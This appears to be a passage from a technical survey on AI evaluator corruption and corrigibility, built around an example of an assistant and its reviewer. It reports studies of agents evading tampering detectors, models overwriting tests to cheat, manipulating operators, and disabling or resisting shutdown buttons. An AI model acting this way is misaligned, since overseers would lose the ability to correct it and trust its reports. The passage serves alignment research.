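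Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Such fading would help a reviewer's long-term beliefs but do little for the marks, since a reviewer normally marks a report soon after reading it, when the effect is strongest. The experiment with message limits suggests capping the length of reports and giving reviewers more time per claim as an easy precaution. Hackenburg and colleagues found that this makes the AI less persuasive, but did not test whether it makes people more accurate.

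### Debate

The main reply is that evaluators can have help, and Uesato and colleagues mention two forms of it. In *amplification*, the evaluator uses the trained system as an assistant. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges which one won. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, which would make honesty the better strategy.

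Debate aims to shrink the bonus $b(k)$ from the earlier calculation for wrong reports, though it doesn't remove the bonus from the objective. If a critic points out the missing regions and the persuasive report's bonus falls from 2 to 0.8, the honest report wins by 1 to 0.8. The critic only has to expose enough to bring the difference in bonus below the difference in merit. But if a misleading critic persuades the reviewer to mark the honest report down to 0.7, the wrong report wins again.

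Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) report the best-known favourable result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues, but their judges could not read the passage. Two models that had read it argued for different answers and could quote from it. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. With weaker language models as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, as one would expect if the truth is easier to argue for.

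Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, with language models as judges. Debate did better than a single adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer. It also did better than letting the judge answer alone on reading tasks where the debaters had information the judge lacked, but this comparison gave mixed results on tasks where the debaters and judge had the same information, such as mathematics. Stronger debaters again made judges more accurate, but by less than in the earlier work.

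The company's reviewer is often in the favourable situation, because the assistant has read the sales data and the reviewer hasn't. A second assistant with access to the same data could quote the regions that the report left out. The evidence gives less reason to expect help when the difficulty is in the reasoning, as in a forecast built on a complicated model. These studies also measured how well judges did with particular debaters. They didn't establish that judges would stay accurate if developers trained the debaters for a long time on those judges' verdicts, which is when the REALab detector failed.

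One theoretical objection to debate is that a dishonest debater can divide a false claim into so many smaller ones that neither the judge nor the opponent can find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a format in which one system breaks the claim down and the other estimates the probability that each part is true. In this format, an honest debater can provably win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The proof assumes that the main conclusion doesn't depend on very small changes in those probabilities, so it wouldn't cover a sales forecast that turns from profit to loss when one of its estimates changes slightly.

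## Why an indifferent agent does not protect its evaluators

Suppose the assistant is gathering material for a report when it notices that an outsider has broken into the computer that holds the reviewer's records and is rewriting the notes the reviewer relies on. If the assistant ignores the intrusion and files the report, it scores 1.0. If it stops to warn someone, it has less time for the report and scores 0.9. The optimal assistant stays silent because the score comes from a frozen model of the reviewer, which nothing that happens to the real reviewer or the records can change.

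An assistant in this position is *indifferent*, meaning that its score is the same whatever happens to the evaluator. Indifference removes the reward for corrupting the evaluator, but also any reward for keeping them informed, unharmed and uncorrupted by others, because both rewards would have to reach the score through the same arrow, $E \to S$.

An assistant trained on the reviewer's real marks would sometimes do better. Suppose the outsider's changes shift the assistant's marks by 0.3 and a warning undoes the shift.

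| Outsider's effect on the marks | Ordinary assistant, silent | Ordinary assistant, warns | Indifferent assistant, silent | Indifferent assistant, warns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers them by 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Raises them by 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The ordinary assistant warns the company when the corruption lowers the assistant's marks but not when it raises them, while the indifferent assistant stays silent in both cases.

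The calculation is the same whatever the source of the corruption, such as a failing disk that scrambles the notes or another AI system that flatters the reviewer to improve its own marks. Adding other indifferent assistants wouldn't help, because each would lose 0.1 by giving a warning. The company may also be slow to notice, since the frozen model keeps producing sound marks while the real reviewer makes decisions from false notes. The damage reaches the assistant's training only when the company retrains the model on the reviewer's recent marks.

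An indifferent assistant might even take advantage of the damage, as the barging agent did when it took the short path after an accident cleared it.

### Corruption that decoupling ignores

Decoupled approval has the same limitation. Uesato and colleagues write that when the evaluator's ratings don't penalise tampering, one can't expect decoupled agents to actively avoid corrupting the feedback, though it is desirable that they don't pursue such corruption.

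The same applies when someone else corrupts the scores. Suppose the outsider adds 5 points to every score until somebody gives a warning. Those points cancel on average, just as they would if the assistant had added them, so the assistant gains nothing by giving the warning.

The agent's only possible reason to warn someone is the evaluator's rating of that proposal. An evaluator who doesn't know about the intrusion may see the warning as a delay and rate it at 0.9, against 1.0 for filing the report. An evaluator who already knew about the intrusion would rate the warning higher but wouldn't need it.

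Uesato and colleagues recommend combining decoupling with a detector that penalises tampering, so that tampering the detector misses at least earns no reward. The company could similarly ask its reviewer to rate warnings highly as a matter of policy. The protection would then come from the ratings and would cover only the kinds of corruption the reviewer had thought of.

### The shutdown button

The problem first appeared in work on how to shut an AI down. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI then has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent, so that it gains nothing by interfering.

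Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study a version with a shutdown button. They call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. In their model, the agent takes an action $a$, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent takes a final action. One utility function, $U_N$, describes its normal task, and another, $U_S$, rewards it for shutting down. The agent maximises

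$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button,} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody does,} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is a compensation term:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a].$$

If somebody presses the button, the second part of $f$ cancels the expected value of $U_S$ and leaves $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a]$, which is also what the agent expects if nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues conclude that the agent will not accept even a small loss in its normal task to change the probability of a press.

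An indifferent agent won't take time away from its normal task just to change the probability that its button is pressed. The designer wants this when the action would lock the programmers out. But repairing a broken button also changes the probability of a press, so if the repair takes a minute away from the normal task, the agent leaves the button broken.

Soares and colleagues describe the problem in a closely related case. An agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and it could make the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button. Suppose this takes a little extra work, and that machines that ignore the button would do great damage after a press.

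| Software | Normal value | Shutdown value | Compensation $f$ | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |
| Obeys the button | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores the button, because the compensation rises to cover the whole loss of 100. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however large the damage. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) reports that another version of utility indifference also fails to make AI systems preserve shutdown behavior in the subagents they create.

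The formula can also give the agent a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose its normal task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button goes unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10. For the same reason, it would remove a device that pressed the button on heads. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix this, but consider the neglect of shutdown behaviour harder to fix.

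Soares et al. (2015) informally define corrigibility to include a tendency to repair broken safety measures, or at least tell the programmers about them, but their five formal conditions leave this out. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also sets repair aside to concentrate on whether agents would resist shutdown. Arbital's *Utility indifference* keeps a related requirement, that the AI should want to preserve the button but try neither to cause nor to prevent a press, and describes this as an open problem.

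*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) suggests a practical safeguard, which is to build the agent and the button so that disabling the button would take substantial resources that an indifferent agent would rather use for its task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) adds that its method doesn't strictly discourage the agent from blocking an update when doing so has no downside for the agent, so interference should always have at least a small one. These measures protect the button only from the agent. If repairing the button also takes resources, that discourages the agent from repairing it.

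*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, closes part of the gap. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe it as a path-specific objective. Let $H$ be the human's instruction, with 1 for "continue" and 0 for "shut down". The agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)],$$

where "do" means that the calculation sets the instruction by hand, whatever the agent did beforehand. The agent must therefore prepare for both instructions without gaining from making either one more likely. On the building site, the software that obeys the button now scores $9.9 + 0 = 9.9$, while the software that ignores it scores $10 - 100 = -90$. The agent also has a reason to repair a broken wire between the button and the machines.

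But an indifferent agent has no reason to help the human give the right instruction. Carey and Everitt call a human *vigilant* if they request shutdown whenever, given their information, they would expect shutdown to be better than letting the agent continue. In one of their examples, manipulating the operator brings the agent a small direct reward and sometimes stops the operator from requesting a shutdown they need. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the operator, which gives the operator an expected utility of $-1/4$, compared with 0 for shutting down. Causal indifference thus protects the mechanism that carries out an instruction, but not the human's judgement in giving it. In the company example, a causally indifferent assistant might keep the reviewer's submit button working while the reviewer fills in the form from false notes.

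### Preserving feedback because it is informative

An agent that wants to satisfy people but is unsure what they want has a reason to keep their feedback reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) in 2016. In CIRL, the agent's payoff is the human's utility, which the agent doesn't know in advance and must infer from what the human does.

Their *off-switch game* of 2017 applies this to shutdown. Suppose an agent thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 1 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Acting immediately is worth 0.2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent waits for a human who knows whether the action is good and allows it only if it is, waiting is worth 0.6 on average. Disabling the switch would therefore lower the agent's expected payoff. Uesato and colleagues note that this kind of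 uncertainty also encourages an agent to maintain reliable feedback mechanisms.

In the intruder case, suppose the assistant doesn't know whether the company cares more about a supplier's price or its reliability. A report with the right emphasis is worth 1, and one with the wrong emphasis is worth 0. The assistant could learn which matters more from the reviewer's notes, but only if a warning leads someone to restore them. If the two possibilities are equally likely, silence is worth 0.5 and warning is worth $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. The assistant therefore warns the company without any separate reward for protecting the reviewer.

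This motive weakens as the assistant becomes more confident. If it is 95% sure that the company cares about price, silence is worth 0.95, so it stays silent. It has no more reason to warn anyone if that confidence is misplaced. Uesato and colleagues point out that getting accurate uncertainty estimates from neural networks is difficult.

The assistant may also find the information elsewhere. If reading old emails would settle the question with a penalty of 0.05, reading them is worth 0.95, and again the assistant doesn't warn anyone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a corresponding condition in the off-switch game, where an agent with another source of the same information may prefer to disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

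An agent with this motive also protects the information rather than the person who supplies it. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, an operator wants one of three options, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Manipulating the operator brings a slight gain but makes them ask for the next number up, with 0 following 2. A CIRL agent that knows this manipulates the operator and then corrects for the shift, so it chooses 1 when asked for 2. If it is wrong about how the operator responds, the expected utility falls to $-2/3$, whereas it would have been $2/3$ if the agent had left the operator alone and followed the request. Similarly, if the intruder added exactly 2 points to every mark in the records, an assistant that knew this could subtract them and would not need to warn anyone.

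Other failures come from the relationship between the agent and the human. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. When the human isn't fully rational, an agent that acts on its own estimate of the human's preferences can also do better than one that obeys, so it may have little reason to make sure it keeps receiving instructions.

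An AI can stop treating people's feedback as evidence of what they want. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* describes a hypothetical AI that plans food for a meetup. In training, people state their wishes independently of anything the AI does, and it learns to treat what they say as a sign of a fixed inner preference. After deployment, people object right after it suggests something. Once the AI works out that they are reacting to its suggestions, it may conclude that their objections aren't evidence of the preference it is rewarded for satisfying, and stop respecting those objections.

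A more basic objection is that the off-switch result, as Hudson observes, requires an agent that is already trying to maximise the human's utility, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that maximises what its programmers have defined as people's internal satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and eager for data, but it would still resist people who wanted to switch it off to stop it drugging them. It is unsure only about how to meet the definition, so its uncertainty doesn't lead it to let people correct the programmers' mistake, which is in the definition itself.

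### A reward for protecting the reviewer

The company could instead reward protection directly by adding 0.3 to the score whenever the reviewer is intact at the end of the day. Warning someone about the intruder then scores $0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2$, while staying silent scores 1.0.

Now suppose that instead of an intruder, there is a colleague who has written to the reviewer to point out that the reviewer's marks are too generous to reports with attractive charts. The reviewer would welcome this criticism and change their standards. If the company defines "intact" as having the same standards as before, the assistant loses the 0.3 by letting the message through. Hiding the message takes 0.1 off the score but keeps the 0.3, for a total of 1.2, against 1.0 for passing it on. These numbers are the same as for the intruder, so any assistant that stops the intruder because of this reward will also stop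 the colleague.

The 0.3 reward for the reviewer's state gives the assistant an instrumental control incentive on that state, as would any reward for it. If the reviewer's state did not affect the score, the assistant would have no reason to protect the reviewer.

A better definition of "intact" would make the incentive less harmful. For example, the company could count a change as damage only if the reviewer would object to it after hearing all the facts. The colleague's criticism would then not count as damage, but someone would have to judge what the reviewer would object to, and the assistant would gain by influencing that judgement.

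Work on shutdown has run into similar difficulties. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses five separate utility terms, one of which preserves access to the off-switch. For a single step, this term subtracts the absolute difference between how well the switch is expected to work before and after the agent's action. The agent loses 1 point for breaking a working switch, but also for repairing a broken one, so the term as written discourages repair as well as damage.

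Strongly rewarding an agent for preservation creates the opposite problem. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) discusses the objection that an agent that values being shut down would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down, but argues that this problem is not so serious. Carey and Everitt note that an agent required to keep a human vigilant might do so through manipulation. An assistant with such a goal might invent threats to keep the reviewer watchful.

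### A duty to report

The company could reward the assistant for reporting suspected corruption to a separate security team, whatever happens to the reviewer afterwards. Hiding the colleague's criticism would then earn the assistant nothing.

A general duty to be truthful wouldn't be enough. Nayebi's truthfulness term gives the full score if every sentence the assistant sends is true, so an assistant that sends nothing also gets the full score. The company has to reward the report itself or penalise its absence, and each option has its own problem.

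| Rule | Score for reporting the intruder | Score for silence | Other behaviour that may pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.2 for every report | 1.1 | 1.0 | Reporting corruption that doesn't exist |
| Add 0.2 if the security team confirms the report | 1.1 | 1.0 | Causing corruption in order to report it, or misleading the team |
| Subtract 0.3 if the team finds corruption the assistant knew about but didn't report | 0.9 | 0.7 | Avoiding evidence of corruption, or hiding it from the team |

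The penalty in the last row works only if the team is likely enough to discover the corruption. If the team discovers it with probability $d$, silence scores $1 - 0.3d$ on average, so the assistant reports the intruder only when $d$ is above one third. Soares and colleagues object to penalties more generally because they encourage an agent to search for bad behaviour that the definition doesn't cover.

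The company can reduce the incentive to cause corruption by borrowing an idea from path-specific objectives. It would reward the assistant for reporting corruption only if that corruption would have existed had the assistant taken a default action, such as writing its report and changing nothing else. This requires a reliable estimate of what would have happened, and it doesn't stop the assistant from misleading the security team.

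A duty to report therefore removes the incentive to control the reviewer's condition but creates an incentive to control what the security team believes. This can still be worthwhile, because the team answers a narrower question. The team may be able to tell from access logs whether someone altered a file, provided the assistant can't edit the logs. The logs help much less if another AI has used flattery to make the reviewer gradually more lenient, because the team would then have to judge what the reviewer's standards should be.

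An indifferent assistant needs a smaller reward to fulfill its duty to report. If the outsider is raising an ordinary assistant's marks by 0.3, the assistant scores 1.3 by staying silent and 0.9 by reporting the intrusion, so the reward for a report must exceed 0.4. An indifferent assistant gains nothing from the inflated marks, so any reward above 0.1 is enough.

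## Methods that try to prevent the influence itself

A duty to report helps only once something has begun to corrupt the reviewer. The company could instead try to prevent the assistant from changing the reviewer. It could hide the assistant's work from people, deduct points for every change the assistant causes, or train a detector to catch tampering. These methods target the influence itself, not just the reward for it. But they work only to the extent that the company can block or measure the influence, and they can reward the assistant for getting past the block or the measurement.

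### Training only on answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an *oracle*, an AI that can act only by answering questions. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, aims to escape, and can find an answer that would lead its readers to release it.

A *counterfactual oracle* earns reward only for answers that no person sees. Each answer has a small chance of *erasure*, in which case an automatic judge later scores it against what happened in the world. If the answer is not erased, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down, and people read the answer only after that.

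Suppose the company asks for next quarter's revenue, $F$, and the oracle answers $o$. Let $I_E$ be 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$R = I_E \cdot S(F,o),$$

where $S$ is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives the highest expected score to an honest expectation. One example is $-(F-o)^2$, whose average during erasures is

$$-\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E) - \big(\mathbb{E}[F \mid E] - o\big)^2.$$

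Nobody reads an erased answer, so $o$ cannot change $F$, and the best answer is $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the expected revenue if nobody sees the forecast. The oracle gains nothing by writing an answer that persuades readers to release it, because its reward counts only when nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the other copy.

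Erasing an answer does prevent its influence, since the answer never reaches anyone. But the company asks questions in order to read the answers, and the ones it reads can still change people. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrate this with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the public sees a prediction, that company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure, so a company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. During training, the network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones.

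Under the same formula, an oracle scored on profits after publication would do best by predicting 10.5 for that company, since $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. This prediction would raise the profit by 4.5 and get a perfect score. The counterfactual oracle's prediction raises the profit by 1.8, and the oracle gets no reward for that increase.

Sometimes people want a prediction to influence its readers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them. A counterfactual oracle suits this purpose because it describes what would happen if nobody heeded the warning. The paper also proposes a version in which answers are erased only in the model the oracle uses for planning. The company would then lose no real answers, but it would depend on that model being accurate.

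With real erasures, the company has to block every route by which the hidden answer could reach people. It also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The company needs a judge that the oracle can't manipulate, since the judge is now the only thing worth influencing. The question must also have an outcome that a machine can check. If the company asks whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment after an erasure so that the judge can score the answer.

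These conditions exclude most of the assistant's reports because their quality is a matter of judgement. If the reviewer graded the erased reports, the score would again depend on a person.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of harmless options, such as yes and no. An assistant that can only recommend "launch" or "don't launch" cannot flatter anyone or explain its recommendation. Combinations of answers must also be safe. Two oracles that each give a five-bit answer can together produce any of 1,024 messages, some of which may be unsafe even if each five-bit answer is safe alone. Even a one-word answer can be self-fulfilling, as when investors buy the stock that the oracle names.

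### Protecting the objective, not the person

Isolation can also apply to the goal an AI learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while already trying to maximise it. An agent that can affect what it learns may steer its learning towards a reward function that is easy to maximise.

Let $h$ be the full record of the agent's actions and observations, and $\mu$ a possible environment. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the probability it gives to each reward function $R$ has the form

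$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

A reward-learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment determines which reward function is right and the agent's history matters only as evidence about the environment. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's choice of policy can't change the average of the reward functions the process may end up with. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent can't choose a policy that it expects to shift its beliefs in a particular direction.

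Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor brings a reward of 1.

| What the parents would say | Type of process | What asking does |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Reveals a fact that either parent could supply |
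| Each parent equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | May change the answer, but not the odds |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", as the child knows | Riggable | Lets the child pick a career by picking a parent |

Unriggability alone doesn't prevent an agent from completely reversing its goal. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The probability that the reward is for a white win is still one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

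A riggable process can also lead an agent to avoid learning. In a grid-world version of the career example, both parents would say "doctor". An agent that hasn't asked gives each career half weight, so the ordinary agent never asks and goes straight for the banker's money. It earns 4.9 by its own estimate but $-0.1$ by the correct reward function. Armstrong and colleagues compare it with an agent that pursues the career the mother would have named if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. That agent becomes a doctor and earns 0.9.

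The second agent has a counterfactual reward function, like the one that led an agent to collect diamonds in Everitt and colleagues' grid world. Armstrong and colleagues show that this method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, a designer tells an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message is not evidence of what the person would have written.

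The guarantee therefore covers the learned objective but not the people who supply it. An assistant that aims for the marks its reviewer would have given in its absence can still wear down the actual reviewer, for convenience or by accident. The designers also have to settle a great deal in advance because, according to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. For example, a reviewer who notices a flaw in the marking scheme after the first month could not pass on the correction.

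### Charging for each change

Suppose a frozen model judges the merit of each report, so that softening the reviewer does not raise the score. A penalty makes the score depend on the reviewer again, by subtracting points for any shift in the reviewer's standards. Report A has a merit of 1.0 but shifts the standards by 0.5, while report B has a merit of 0.9 and does not shift them. With a penalty weight of 0.4, A scores $1.0 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$ and B still scores 0.9, so the assistant writes B.

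The company can penalize only the influence it measures. If its questionnaire registers just 0.2 of the shift, A scores $1.0 - 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.92$ and beats B. A weight above 0.5 would put B ahead again, but it would also increase the penalty for every welcome change. Training also favors any version of A whose effects the questionnaire doesn't detect.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to measure such shifts before a content recommender reaches the public. It has four steps:

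1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose.
2. Train a model to infer each person's changing preferences from these records, given an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices.
3. Let the new recommender interact with the simulated people and follow where their preferences go.
4. Compare the result with preferences that the designers consider safe.

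The method uses two safe baselines. One is the person's initial preferences. The other, called *natural preference shifts*, is how preferences would develop under random recommendations. It measures the distance from a baseline by comparing how much a person values the items they chose under the new recommender with how much they would value those items under the baseline preferences. The distance is large if the person now enjoys things they would otherwise have disliked.

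During training, the penalised recommender maximises the sum of three values for the items it chooses, one each under the user's current, initial and natural preferences. The table gives the results for simulated users whose true preferences the researchers knew. A myopic recommender considers only the next choice, and a long-horizon one considers the whole sequence.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
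|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving users into one region of the preference space, where they liked things they would not have liked before. The penalty largely prevented this. The researchers call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The total also favours the penalised versions, because they were trained on it.

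A real company wouldn't know its users' true preferences, so the researchers repeated the test with a learned model of the users. The ranking stayed the same. Judged by the true preferences, the penalised long-horizon recommender scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. But with the learned model, the estimated score for the unpenalised one was 7.17, more than double the true figure. The estimate missed a large part of the harm done by the most harmful recommender, just as the questionnaire missed most of report A's effect.

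The researchers simulated all these users in a setting built to reward manipulation. General side-effect penalties work like the one for preference shifts. They penalize an agent for moving any part of the world away from a baseline, so they too depend on the baseline and on how distance from it is measured.

Asking real people whether an AI has influenced them may not reveal much. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants rated several options before and after talking to an AI. Those who talked to a manipulative AI came to rate the best option lower and the harmful option higher. Yet participants rated the manipulative and neutral systems about equally. A company that wanted to penalize an AI for influencing people would need measurements from before and after the conversation, along with a comparison group.

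Penalising a visible behaviour is easier than penalising a change in someone's mind. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a penalty on agreeing with the user's stated or implied belief. Among all trained models that are no more sycophantic than the model was before training on human preferences, the penalty selects the one closest to what training would otherwise have produced. Any sycophancy the earlier model already had can remain, because that model is the baseline.

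### Detectors under training pressure

A detector flags forbidden acts instead of measuring changes in the reviewer. The detector in REALab made no errors on a held-out agent, yet the agent trained against it tampered in 84% of episodes, often undetected.

The agent took longer to learn to tamper than an agent without a detector. Uesato and colleagues warn about a similar case in which a detector catches tampering early in training, but the agent later learns to evade it. The designers would see the alarms stop and might conclude that the tampering had stopped too. Kumar and colleagues considered adding reliable tampering meters to REALab, but noted that this would assume human supervisors can always detect tampering if they try hard enough.

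Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, ran a similar test on a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The model could overwrite the tests that scored its code in one task, earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis in another, and pad biographies with invented facts in a third. They penalised the model whenever a monitor flagged possible cheating. Some monitors were language models that read its output, and others were *probes*, small classifiers that read its internal activity.

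In the coding task, most runs with a simple penalty still ended in cheating. A monitor's accuracy before training predicted little about how well it would prevent cheating. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy, whose mistakes were random, did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. Random mistakes contain no pattern for a model to learn, so every form of cheating stays risky. With the 90% monitor, the researchers calculate that cheating was worth about 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25.

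Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but put more pressure on the model to evade the monitor. With the heaviest graded penalty, 40% of runs degenerated until the model produced only wrong answers. Easier problems also reduced cheating. Without a monitor, all runs ended in cheating on the hard problems, but only 60% did on the easy ones, where honest work earned reward more often.

Wong and colleagues then combined their best choices, including more sensitive monitors and easier problems. In the medical task, this reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The version with a probe lost 1.2 points of performance, and the version with a language model lost none. On the biographies, the improved language-model monitor cut the rate of cheating by 86.2 points, but the probe cut it by only 9. The researchers still conclude that no method fully removed cheating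 without losing some performance. They tested just one small model, with loopholes they already knew about.

Designers can also add penalties during training as they find new problems. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that does this automatically. One unwanted behaviour grew just as it had without the system, until a penalty explicitly covered it. Adding penalties can therefore address behaviours after someone notices them, but it offers little protection against new ones.

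### An evaluator who is supposed to learn

Suppose report A shifts the reviewer because it reveals that a supplier is insolvent. The report is still worth 1.0, the reviewer's trust in the supplier still falls by 0.5, and the penalty still lowers the score to 0.8. So the assistant writes report B, which omits the news. The calculation gives the same result whether report A informs the reviewer or misleads them.

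The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that experts often distinguish *manipulation*, which works without the person's full awareness or understanding, from *rational persuasion* by honest argument. The distinction is clear enough in the supplier's case. But a company that wants to base a penalty on it needs a baseline, a description of how the reviewer would have changed under acceptable influence alone.

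None of the obvious baselines fits a reviewer who should learn from the reports. If the baseline is the reviewer's initial state, all learning counts as damage. For natural preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline was a person who could see all content and fully control how their own preferences developed, with random recommendations as a rough substitute. The equivalent here might be a random selection of reports, which would leave the reviewer worse informed than good reports would. The company could use a trusted human analyst's reports as the baseline, but then the assistant would be penalized for telling the reviewer any fact the analyst had missed.

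In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define success when an AI can change people's preferences. Each one either could permit undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. The most cautious definition accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that this definition would often recommend doing nothing in realistic cases.

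Kanwal and Tran consider it implausible to stop AI systems from influencing preferences at all, so they propose limits on the influence. One limit, *reflective endorsement*, is based on how dissatisfied the person would be with the whole course of events, judged by their final preferences. A reviewer who learned about the insolvent supplier would probably approve. But a reviewer thoroughly won over by flattery might also approve, because they would be judging the AI by preferences it helped form. Kanwal and Tran therefore treat endorsement as one of several conditions, alongside bounds on manipulation.

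They also model beliefs about the world separately from preferences. This suggests that the company could penalize the assistant only for changing a reviewer's standards, not their beliefs. The assistant could then report the news about the supplier without a penalty for the fact itself. But as they acknowledge, beliefs and preferences often affect each other. A reviewer who learns that three suppliers have lied may reasonably start to demand more evidence from everyone, and the company would have to decide whether to penalize the assistant for that change.

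### Penalties on top of incentive removal

A penalty works better if the assistant gains nothing from the influence the penalty misses. Suppose report A's shift of 0.5 makes the reviewer more lenient, so that an assistant trained on the reviewer's real marks later gains 0.5 from it. Report D is worth only 0.7 and has the same effect on the reviewer, but the questionnaire misses it completely. The questionnaire measures A's effect in full, and the penalty weight is again 0.4.

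| Report | Penalty only | Incentive removal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

B is the best choice only if the company both applies the penalty and removes the incentive. If it relies on the penalty alone and raises its weight to 1.2, A falls to 0.9, but D stays at 1.2 and scores highest, so the stronger penalty trains the assistant to hide its influence. With the incentive removed, D gets no reward for influencing the reviewer, whether or not anyone notices.

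The REALab detector illustrates why Uesato and colleagues recommend this combination. The agent that could raise its score by tampering learned to evade the detector. But the agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from tampering, and it tampered less once the researchers added the detector's penalty. The detector didn't end any of that agent's episodes early.

The comparison comes from a single task, and a secure channel is not available when the reward is a person's opinion. The researchers also did not try the detector together with decoupled approval. The 2026 experiments by Wong and colleagues do not settle the question either, because undetected cheating still increased the underlying reward in their tasks.

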